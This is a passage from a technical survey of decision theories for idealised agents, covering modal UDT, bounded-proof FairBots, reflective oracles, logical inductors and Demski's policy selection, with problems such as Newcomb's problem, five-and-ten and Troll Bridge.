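| 4 and above | the default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

By world 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so the agent can't prove that either leads to any particular one. The agent took both boxes at world 1, so PA does not prove that it one-boxes, and the opaque box stays empty. A program that always took one box would get the million. If two-boxing comes first in the list instead, the agent ends up taking one box and getting nothing, whatever its default.

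A prisoner's dilemma against FairBot has the same formulas, with cooperation in place of one-boxing and FairBot in place of Omega. Modal UDT therefore doesn't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, although PrudentBot does.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as possible on any problem that is provably fair. A problem is provably fair if GL can prove that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, and not on how the agent chose that action or what anyone can prove about it. Newcomb's problem qualifies if Omega runs the agent, but not if Omega searches for proofs.

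For every provably fair problem, there are true axioms that will lead modal UDT to the best available outcome if the programmer adds them to PA. The axioms can state what each action yields, so that the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. The agent cannot stop earlier in its search, because that would require a proof that some action leads to a better outcome. It would then take that action and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best one available, which is impossible.

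*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* develops a stronger version of the result, which Paul Christiano suggested. On a provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory that GL can express, provided that its axioms are enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that a strong enough consistency axiom suffices, even if no axiom describes the problem. Such an axiom lets the agent ignore worlds 0 to n − 1, and if n is large enough, the agent considers only worlds where the truth values of the relevant formulas no longer change.

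Someone still has to choose n, and no choice works for every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, there is an "evil" problem in which the world computes what that theory would do in the same problem, then gives the best outcome to any agent that acts differently and the second-best to any agent that acts the same. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action, but the targeted theory always gets the second-best outcome.

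When an evil problem with two options targets modal UDT with no extra axioms, that agent chooses option 1. A version that also assumes PA is consistent chooses option 2 and gets the better outcome, but it has an evil problem of its own. Arguably, the targeted agent's loss doesn't show poor judgement, because the agent faces a calculation slightly too hard for it. If someone told it the answer, it could do as well as the other version.

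The theorem does not cover predictors that search for proofs, and no similar theorem could, because every modal decision theory, whatever its axioms, loses at least one of two problems. In both, an agent can pull a left or a right lever. In the first problem it wins a prize if PA proves that it pulls the left lever, and in the second it wins if PA proves that it pulls the right one. At world 0 every boxed statement is true in both problems. The agent's formulas refer to the problem only inside boxes, so at world 0 it does the same thing in both. If it pulls the left lever there, PA can't prove that it pulls the right one, so it loses the second problem. If it pulls the right lever there, it loses the first for the same reason.

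A variant of the five-and-ten problem shows a deeper fault in modal UDT. The $10 note is worth nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and $10 otherwise. A program that always takes the note gets $10. Modal UDT, using PA alone and with the $10 first on its list, takes the note only at world 0. Arithmetic is inconsistent at that world, so PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take the note, and the note is worth nothing. The agent concludes from this world alone that taking the $10 yields $0, and from world 1 on it takes the $5. Even with unlimited power to find proofs, the agent has no sound way to tell what would follow from an action it rejects.

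### What the program leaves out

The Haskell program calculates the choice of an imaginary agent that can check every possible proof, and a robot that ran the program would be a different agent. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching Omega, suppose one-boxing is both the default and the first action on the list. PA does not prove that the imaginary agent one-boxes. But the robot's program is an ordinary calculation that ends with "one box", and PA can prove this step by step. Omega would therefore fill the robot's box, even though the formulas on which the robot bases its choice imply that the box is empty.

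A person also has to translate the world into modal formulas before the program can start, which includes finding every predictor and deciding whether each one simulates the agent or searches for proofs about it. The program has no probabilities, so the programmer must work out averages such as the $45 in advance. The program does not learn, because nothing it observes can change the formulas. It also needs a boxed test for every combination of policy and outcome, so the ten-step problem, with its 2^1023 policies, is still too large to solve.

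For small problems that someone has already written in this form, the program can be run and its method is sound. The proof assistant HOL Light contains a machine-checked treatment of GL with an automatic decision procedure.

### Agents that search for proofs of limited length

A more direct way to build a finite agent is to let it search for proofs itself, up to some length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, examined a FairBot that looks only for proofs of up to k characters. It seems that two of these programs playing each other should each search to the limit, find nothing and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

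In fact the programs cooperate if k is large enough. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ₙS mean that S has a proof of at most n characters:

```
If PA proves:    for every k,  □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)
then for some K, PA proves:    for every k > K,  p(k)
```

The function f sets the permitted proof length, and it must grow fast enough with k to leave room for proofs about other proofs. Critch expects that with a well-designed proof system, any f that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough. For the FairBots, p(k) is "the two programs cooperate" and f(k) is simply k. If there is a proof of p(k) within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. PA can verify this reasoning, so the theorem applies and the programs cooperate for every k above some threshold. The theorem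 also shows that if two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof of defection, both will defect when k is large.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer source code. If both limits on proof length are high enough, the two programs cooperate.

This is awkward for causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so a CDT agent in a FairBot's place would expect to gain by printing "defect". But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, because a FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

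These programs always halt, and Critch and colleagues write them out in Python, except for a routine that checks whether a given string is a valid proof. The search goes through every string in alphabetical order. Ten characters are too few even for a proof that DefectBot defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough, but no computer could go through all the strings of that length. Real theorem provers use shortcuts, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for those too. Oesterheld proposes that programs simulate each other instead, which he argues takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that searching for proofs can be more efficient if the programs first try the statements most likely to resolve the circular dependence between them.

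It is less clear whether this approach extends to modal UDT. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that readers could construct finite versions of all their agents, and Critch thought in 2016 that such versions probably existed. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues said it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for all of these agents. Kenny Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares proved a version of the optimality theorem for UDT with limited proof length. However, FairBot cooperates because it finds a proof, whereas modal UDT moves on to a worse outcome only after failing to find one, so another program may have to prove that a long search will find nothing in order to predict modal UDT's choice.

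## Agents with a reflective oracle

Modal UDT does not use probabilities or learn. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes more. An updateless agent could use the same list as its prior. But the list is hard to write if some of the worlds contain agents like the one using it.

### Worlds that contain the agent

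Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that might be producing the data and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI chooses its actions using a similar weighted list of computable worlds. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, a world that contains a second AIXI is uncomputable too, so it isn't on the first one's list. More computing power doesn't solve this because, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, an ordinary oracle makes more worlds computable, but the best predictor for the longer list is again not on it.

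Some short lists of possible opponents contain the agents that use them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only opponents that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the different rounds, its own best strategy is of the same type. Game theorists say that such a list contains a grain of truth. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best strategy may no longer be on it.

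In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but then the first would have foreseen that and chosen tails too. The same problem arises for every pair of choices, so none is consistent. Halting oracles don't solve this, because a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not other machines with halting oracles.

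### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can call the same oracle. Each question names a program and a threshold p. For a program that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

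Consider a program that asks for a prediction of its own output and does the opposite:

```
liar():
    return 1 − O(liar, 1/2)
```

If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rules allow a random answer at that probability. No other probability works. For instance, if the oracle answered 1 30% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 70%, and the rules would then require the oracle to answer 1 every time.

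Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle follows these rules for all programs at once. An oracle can be described by a table that lists its odds for every question. The table determines how often each program outputs 1, and those frequencies determine which tables would be accurate. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one table is accurate about the programs that use it. The theorem applies only because the oracle may use any odds at the threshold, including those between "always 0" and "always 1".

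A program can also use the oracle to estimate a probability. It asks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions are enough to find the probability to within about one in a million.

### UDT written with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues first built a CDT agent. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

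```
E():      return 1 with probability (u1 − u0 + 1) / 2
agent():  return O(E, 1/2)
```

The utilities the agent would get from actions 1 and 0 are u1 and u0. If action 1 is better, E outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. To calculate u1, the CDT agent replaces its action with 1 and leaves everything else in the world unchanged. Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent defects.

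The UDT version calculates u1 and u0 differently. It runs the whole world with a masked oracle, which gives the same answers as the real one except that it always answers 1 to the question (E, ½). The resulting utility is u1. The agent then does the same with a mask that always answers 0 and gets u0. Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
world():
    choice     = O(E, 1/2)          # 1 means take both boxes
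    prediction = O(E, 1/2)
    return 1000 × choice + 1000000 × (1 − prediction)
```

If the mask is 1, both lines return 1 and the payoff is $1,000; if it is 0, the payoff is $1,000,000. After scaling, E outputs 1 with probability about 0.1%, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes one box. The CDT agent would change only `choice` and take both boxes. In counterfactual mugging, the mask changes both the agent's answer on tails and Omega's prediction of it, so the agent pays.

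But the mask changes the answer to only one question. Suppose Omega asks the oracle about the program `agent` instead of about E. The two questions always have the same answer in reality, but the mask doesn't change the answer to Omega's question, so the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. For the same reason, it fails to cooperate with a program that is logically equivalent to itself but written slightly differently. Replacing the mask with a complete reflective oracle that gives the desired answer may be impossible, because such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a program always outputs 1, no reflective oracle can answer 0 when asked whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time.

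If the agent asks a separate question for each observation, it also has the flaw that Dai found in UDT1. In the game with the red and green buttons, the oracle can consistently answer "red" on both turns, because masking just one of these answers to "green" produces a mismatch.

### Conditional oracles and the five-and-ten problem

An EDT agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can fail the five-and-ten problem, even though EDT seems to avoid the need for masks because the agent only has to ask how good things are given each action. If the agent always takes the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so the oracle can return any estimate of how good things are given that action, including one low enough to keep the agent taking the $5.

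*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) observes that this failure is extremely unstable. If the agent took the $10 even once in a million times, its estimate for the $10 would be exactly right. The post therefore defines a conditional oracle, which compares two conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a good outcome given each action. The oracle's answers must be the limit of a sequence of cases in which every possible set of answers has some positive probability. In each of those cases the agent sometimes takes the $10, so the comparison is well defined and favours the $10. The limit must then favour it too, so the agent always takes the $10. The post proves that such an oracle exists for any finite set of programs that always halt.

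This agent explores only in the cases leading up to the limit, so it benefits from exploration without ever having to take the worse note. It is also close to UDT1, because it conditions only on its own output. In counterfactual mugging, if the programmer puts the whole coin toss into the world program and Omega runs the agent's code, the agent and Omega's copy consult the same oracle and give the same answer, so the agent pays.

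The method is less reliable when an agent chooses in two stages. Suppose it can take 0 now or continue, and if it continues it can take either ½ or 1. It should continue and take 1, but always continuing and taking ½ also satisfies the definition. In the cases leading up to the limit, the stages may be correlated, so that the earlier stage usually takes 0 when the later stage would take 1. If it does so 60% of the time, planning to take 1 is worth 0.4 on average, so planning to take ½ looks better. In the limit the agent never takes 0 at the earlier stage, yet this possibility still determines what it does. Games between two such agents can also have good and bad solutions, such as both cooperating or both defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

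### How close this is to a program

For a small problem, a computer can work out the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of questions about programs that always halt. Each program can ask the oracle only questions from that set, and only a limited number of times. They turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can compute them. With n questions and at most B calls per program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players, which is three for the liar program, with its one question and one call.

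No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers to all questions. If one could, a second program could use the same method to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the second program's own output, without calling the oracle, and then output the opposite. The second program's output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, and that answer would be wrong.

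Leike and colleagues found an algorithm whose answers converge on those of a reflective oracle. It numbers all possible questions and, at stage k, has a table of approximate answers to the first k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their outputs contradict the table. If the table passes, the algorithm adds another question and makes the answers more precise. If no extension of the table passes, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. For instance, a table that lists 1 as the liar program's output fails once the algorithm has run the program long enough for it to output 0.

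Each stage has a finite number of possible tables, so the algorithm can return to it only a finite number of times, and every answer eventually settles. One can stop the algorithm at any time and use its current answers, but it might have changed them later, so an agent that relies on them never knows whether its choice is final. The search is also enormous, with about 10^30 possible tables for ten questions with answers in steps of 1/1,024.

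The oracle solves the problem of the missing worlds. Leike and colleagues showed that the list of all worlds computable with a given reflective oracle includes worlds that contain Bayesian agents using the same list. The best strategy in each of these worlds is also computable with the oracle.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs. It also gives a full proof that Bayesian players in a known repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had not stated or proved this result entirely correctly.

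When the players don't know the game, Bayesian learning can fail. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of Matching Pennies always chooses heads and wins only a third of the time. It never tries anything else because, under its prior, any change will probably lead to zero reward forever. Players do converge if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acting on it for a while, and then picking again. But these players update on what they observe and converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the result does not provide a learning version of UDT.

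The results require all players to share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues doubt that real players would. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. Under one reflective oracle, both keep left, and under another, both keep right. Both oracles are consistent, but the drivers crash if they consult different ones. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption more sensible for a single agent that uses the oracle to predict both itself and its world.

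### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an agent of this kind. It learns to predict its own behaviour and picks the action that looks best if it goes on behaving as predicted, rather than planning all its future moves. Catt and colleagues argued that it would learn to act well, assuming that its list of possible strategies included its own, but they did not show how to construct such a list. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle.

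Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the separation between agent and environment. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. It gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can describe, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code than one with two different agents. The agent therefore expects similar agents to behave alike, without being told which parts of the world resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. But it reasons like an updating EDT agent, so it would presumably refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging and would pay in XOR blackmail.

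Kusum studies prediction alone, in worlds that the predictor can describe only in part. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern. A predictor with a reflective oracle always learns it, because its own forecasts are computable with the oracle, so one of its hypotheses follows the rule for the repeated bits and copies those forecasts for the rest. The predictor's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's by only a limited amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. If that amount is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct repeated bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

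All these agents depend on a reflective oracle, which real programs lack. Demski objects that the oracle lets a computation look ahead to the result of any other computation, including its own future choices. An agent can easily trust a later self whose choices it can foresee, so results about oracle agents do not explain how an agent could trust a later self that it cannot predict. The oracle also removes most of the logical uncertainty that Dai's subroutine M was supposed to handle, since the agent can query the oracle to learn what a program will do. Demski considers logical inductors a more suitable starting point for agents that must act before they have finished calculating.

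## Choosing a policy with a logical inductor

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs. It is an ordinary program, so unlike a reflective oracle, it could run inside a real agent that must act before finishing its calculations. Its probabilities were a natural candidate for the ones Dai's subroutine M was supposed to supply.

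Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement about betting.

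### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor works like a stock market in which every sentence has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence, so a price of 75 cents means 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps adding theorems to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters.

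Traders are polynomial-time programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. A trader's success is measured by the value of its cash and shares in every possible world consistent with the theorems on the list. The trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how far this value can fall but none to how high it can rise. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

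Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents as n grew. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sold one share a day would make an average of 10 cents a day for ever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents, sell it at every other price, and profit whatever the price was. A trader whose orders change continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, and the inductor can choose that price. Reflective oracles handle the liar program in a similar way, by answering at random.

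Garrabrant and colleagues compute the prices by combining traders from an infinite list into a "supertrader", adding more each day, and setting prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. Each trader has a limited budget, so its losses can't cancel out another trader's unlimited profits. Since every trader eventually joins, none can make unlimited money.

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the inductor learns to assign this a high probability before each run finishes. It learns what its current prices are, and it learns to treat its future prices as more reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit,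 and proved that ten other properties from the literature follow.

Almost all of these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and the market would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and point out that it does not select which questions to reason about.

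Alex Flint wrote a simple working version to accompany a guide for software engineers, and it is available as Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*. The user supplies an observation and a trading algorithm at each update, and the program searches for prices that this algorithm cannot exploit. After the first update in the sample run, it gives probability 1 to "the sky is blue" and probability 0 to "the sky is blue or the sky is green". These probabilities are inconsistent, because the second sentence is true whenever the first is, but the logical induction criterion allows such errors early on. After the second update, the two probabilities are swapped, which is consistent because the sky could be green.

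The full algorithm is too slow to be practical. The number of price lists it may have to try grows exponentially with the number of sentences, and it has to check each list against every possible world. Thirty unrelated sentences give about a billion worlds.

### Actions the agent never takes

The obvious way to build an agent from an inductor is to use its market to estimate the expected payoff given each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant described two obstacles to this in 2017.

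The first, which is the market's equivalent of a spurious proof, appears when the agent faces the five-and-ten problem over and over. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes two conditional bets each round. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 note, and that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10 note. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is void because its condition was false. The trader loses no money, so it can make the same bets every round, and the agent takes the $5 for ever.

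One repair is to make the agent explore, for example by taking any action to which the market gives a probability below 1%. This resembles the chicken rule, and it makes the trader lose money on its second bet, so the agent learns to take the $10 about 99% of the time. But in other problems, taking a bad action 1% of the time could be disastrous.

Garrabrant considered another fault more serious. Suppose the agent receives the value of the note it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that always took the $5 would get $105 a round once the market had learned to predict this, while one that always took the $10 would get only $10. But the agent can look up the market's probability before it acts, and the market can't predict when the agent will explore. So in exploration rounds the bonus is the same whichever note the agent takes, and taking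 the $10 earns $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 and forgoes more than $90 a round. Bell and colleagues found the same failure in agents that learn the values of actions.

For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot predict the occasional exploratory defection, so defecting looks profitable. The agent then defects more often, and the opponent learns to defect too.

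### Computations the agent cannot forget

The second obstacle concerns counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $100, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. By the time Omega asks, the agent has calculated that the digit is even.

With an ordinary coin, an updateless agent evaluates its policies under a prior that gives each result a probability of ½. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its prices on day n don't come from conditioning an original set of probabilities on theorems. The agent therefore can't recover a prior by removing one theorem.

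Garrabrant's own version uses a bit that the agent knows and a powerful predictor does not. The agent again receives the value of the note it takes. If the bit is 1, it also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the $10 on 1 and the $5 on 0, which is worth ½ × $110 + ½ × $5 = $57.50. An agent that uses its current market takes the $10 whichever value the bit has, and gets $10, because on 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0, and on 0 there is no bonus to earn.

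Similarly, a person who sometimes has secrets may do well to refuse certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, although each such refusal puts them at some disadvantage.

Garrabrant tried to use a universal inductor to supply the missing prior. This is a logical inductor that starts with no theorems and assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits, where each bit can stand for the truth or falsehood of a sentence. At every stage it has a proper probability distribution, so it can take in theorems by ordinary conditioning. Conditioning on the theorems of PA or set theory gives an inductor for that theory. An agent could therefore choose its policy using the probabilities from before the conditioning.

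This failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, while the agent needs to be uncertain about the results of calculations. A short program can print the digits of π. A string that matches π for a million digits and then differs needs a longer program, so a universal inductor gives it a much lower probability. Even without any axioms, a powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits assigns high probability to the correct later ones. When the agent considers what would happen if Omega's digit were odd, the inductor gives that possibility almost no weight.

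Demski (2017), in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, tried averaging over many problems. Suppose Omega plays the game with one digit of π after another. Always paying then earns about $45 a round, and always refusing earns nothing. Demski's agent learns to pay by tracking what each strategy would have earned on average so far and switching when another strategy's average is far enough above that of its current one.

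The result depends on how the programmer arranges the problems into a sequence, which acts as a prior. If the sequence contains only the even digits, paying loses $10 every time and the agent refuses, although each choice it faces is the same as before. The method also needs someone to supply logical counterfactuals, which specify what each unused strategy would have earned.

### Choosing early and acting late

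Later that year, Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using the same inductor at two different times. The agent runs the market for a small number of steps, f(n), and uses those early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market to step n and lets the policy read the later prices:

```
m      = f(n)                      # much smaller than n, e.g. log n
best   = the policy p with the highest  E_m( U | policy = p )
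policy = a random policy if exploring, otherwise best
action = policy(P_n)
```

Here E_m is the market's expected value at step m, U is utility, and P_n is the full set of prices at step n. With base-2 logarithms, an agent facing problem number 1,000,000 would choose its policy after 20 market steps and act after 1,000,000 steps.

At step 20, the market may not yet trade any sentences about a number as large as 1,000,000. The agent therefore estimates how well each policy does on an unspecified problem whose early stage is step 20. The policy can take the actual problem into account later, when it reads the prices at step n.

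Each policy is a program, and the list of candidates grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If the list grew too fast, it would always contain many new policies with badly wrong estimates, and the agent would tend to pick whichever the market had overrated most. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting against the policies at the top, which corrects their estimates.

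The agent in this design explores whole policies, and it decides at the early stage when to explore. A predictor with more than f(n) steps can therefore compute whether the agent is exploring and which policy it has picked. This should fix the problem that kept Garrabrant's agent from getting its bonus. If the agent tries the policy "take the $5", the market at step n can predict this, and the agent receives the bonus.

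Demski goes through several test problems:

- **Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin.** At step f(n), the market cannot yet compute Omega's digit and gives each result a probability of about ½. Paying on an even digit is therefore worth $45, so the agent chooses that policy and follows it even when the market at step n shows that the digit is even.
- **Agent Simulates Predictor.** The predictor runs the market for g(n) steps, which is fewer than n, so the agent could work out her prediction before it acts. If f(n) is much smaller than g(n), she can in turn work out which policy the agent chose. The best policy is to take one box whatever the later prices show, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If she fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and collect almost $50 more on average.
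- **XOR blackmail.** The predictor simulates the agent with the letter added to its list of known facts. Whether the agent pays affects when the letter arrives but not how often there are termites, so the early market gives a higher value to refusing.

Proof-based UDT failed the Agent Simulates Predictor problem when it proved what the prediction would be before choosing. This agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction.

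Another of Demski's examples resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. An agent using policy selection plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before the market's prices reflect that the agent exists. If the programmer gives the market axioms about the agent from the start, the agent may already know too much to choose that policy.

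The outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is less clear. Demski thought the agent might learn to cooperate slightly more often than it expects its opponent to, but had no proof.

The design doesn't need a separate theory of logical counterfactuals. For the ten-line UDT1.1 program, a programmer had to write the world as a function of the policy. Here the early market's ordinary conditional expectations provide such a function, because its prices don't yet settle which policy the agent will choose. Stopping the market at a different step would give a different function, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges that none of them is uniquely correct.

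To turn this into an executable agent, a programmer would have to choose the order in which policies join the list, a time limit for each policy, and f, all of which Demski left open. The programmer would also have to write each decision problem as a program. The agent would then always return an action, but only after running the inductor to step n.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem that rests on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 5. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, in which case the agent gets 0. The agent should obviously cross when it isn't exploring. Demski sketches an argument that it will stop doing so:

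1. Suppose that by step f(n) the market's list of theorems includes "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Because of the theorem, the market at step f(n) values crossing at 0 and the stream at 5, so the best policy is to take the stream.
4. The agent must therefore have crossed because it was exploring.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
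6. This shows that if the theorem is on the list, it is true.
7. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove step 6. By Löb's theorem, they also prove that the agent gets 0 if it crosses.
8. Once this proof is on the list, the agent crosses only when it explores.

The argument applies once n is large enough for the early market's prices to reflect proofs of this kind, even if the agent initially expects crossing to be safe. *Troll Bridge* describes a simpler logical-inductor agent that may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

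A smaller f helped with the logical coin because the digits get harder to compute as n grows, so the market at step f(n) can always be too early to have worked them out. The Troll Bridge proof doesn't get harder as n grows. Suppose it reaches the list at step 1,000 of the market. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent won't see the proof until problem number 2^1000, but it will eventually see it under any f that grows without limit. If f stopped growing, the agent might never see the proof, but it would choose every later policy using the same immature prices.

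In an earlier version of the problem, the agent does not explore. It searches for proofs about each action, as modal UDT does, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. If this agent crossed despite a proof that crossing is worth −10, it must also have proved a better payoff, so PA would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again concludes that crossing is worth −10. Staying off the bridge is understandable here, because the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent, but it is harder to defend in an agent that weighs probabilities. In the probabilistic version, the agent would refuse to cross even if it stood to lose a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

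*Troll Bridge* concludes that agents need the chicken rule or exploration to avoid acting on spurious proofs like those in the five-and-ten problem, but that the troll can punish any crossing these methods cause. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't have this particular problem. It never looks for proofs, so it keeps crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

Paul Christiano questioned the argument in a comment on Demski's post, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money was determined to get the agent across. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money if the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, but he agreed that the point needed checking. Step 3 can fail in a variant of the inductor that responds less completely to proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) considers this variant worth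 pursuing if someone can find a principled reason for the less complete response. It adds that an agent can also pass easily by using counterfactuals instead of conditioning on its action, but that someone must still say which counterfactuals are right.

### When to stop the first market

The rest of the design depends on f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the prices are still close to arbitrary and the policy may be a bad one. If it chooses too late, the market has already computed Omega's digit or the predictor's decision, and the agent behaves like an updateful one. If the market needs 200 steps to price payoffs sensibly but can compute the digit in 50, no stopping point works.

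Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" for this reason. Its results describe what the agent will converge to for a given f, but not how to choose f. A slower f covers more logical coins, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies.

Commenters suggested ways around this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the first prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage in which the agent uses an even earlier market to decide how to use the market at f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a market that has learned very little. Soto thinks no general method can find the right point, because that would require already knowing which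 information the agent should ignore.

In UDT2, a less precisely defined relative of policy selection, the agent instead decides for itself how long to think before it commits to a policy. But Demski (2019) points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the agent's early beliefs would have to be good enough for it to recognize how unreliable they are. Otherwise it might commit immediately, and logical induction gives essentially no guarantee that it won't.

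### Two agents that both want to decide first

Demski's 2019 post also argues that deciding early works badly when several agents do it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If an updateless driver commits to never swerving, an updateful opponent who can see this will swerve. Two updateless drivers would each want to commit before the other does, and if both commit, they crash.

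Ideally, each agent would work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own policy, then choose the policy that leads the other to respond most favourably. This is harder than choosing a single action, yet the race to commit first leaves less time for it. An agent that waits to learn more about the other can make a better choice, but the other may commit first.

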